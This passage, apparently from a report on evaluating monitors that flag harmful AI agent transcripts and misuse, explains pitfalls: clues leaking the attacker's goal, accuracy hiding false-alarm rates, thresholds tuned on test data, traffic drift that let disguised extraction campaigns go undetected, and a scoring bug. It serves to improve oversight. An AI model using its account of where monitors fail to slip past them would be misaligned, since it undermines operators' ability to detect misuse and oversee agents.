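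The Oxford benchmark had a possible clue of this kind, because the model that wrote the agent's messages knew the attacker's goal. The researchers rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without revealing the goal, and one of their monitors flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before the rewrite. The small difference is reassuring, though the test covered only one monitor and one possible clue.

Accuracy on balanced data doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor will raise in use. If half the test cases are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate is 90% accurate, and so is one with 81% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On a million harmless conversations, the first would raise 100,000 false alarms and the second 10,000. Since misuse is rare on most services, that difference matters far more to an operator than their equal accuracy.

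Another common mistake is to choose the threshold on the data used for the final score. In the Oxford benchmark's main results, each monitor uses the threshold that gave the best timing on the test transcripts within the budget. When the researchers chose thresholds on separate harmless transcripts instead, the share of attacks flagged in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The monitor that judges the latest action had done better than the one that reads only the current message, but it did worse with thresholds set in advance. Recall hardly changed, so an evaluator who checked only recall would have missed the problem.

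Setting thresholds on separate data works well only if there is enough of it. The researchers had 58 harmless transcripts, so the threshold for a 10% false-positive target depended on the six or so with the highest scores. The actual false-positive rates on the test data ranged from 1.3% to 13%.

Traffic also changes over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports that one detector caught 21% to 24% of disguised campaigns in the weeks of traffic used to develop it, but none in weeks the researchers had not used. An evaluator should therefore set aside some later traffic and test on it only once, after all settings are final.

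Software faults can make a good monitor look useless. Pramod and colleagues found that when they left one model's reasoning mode on, the model ran out of space before it wrote a score, and their software recorded the lowest score each time. The AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance, but rose to 0.97 with the reasoning mode off. The fault was visible without labels because the monitor produced only 10 different scores instead of 303.
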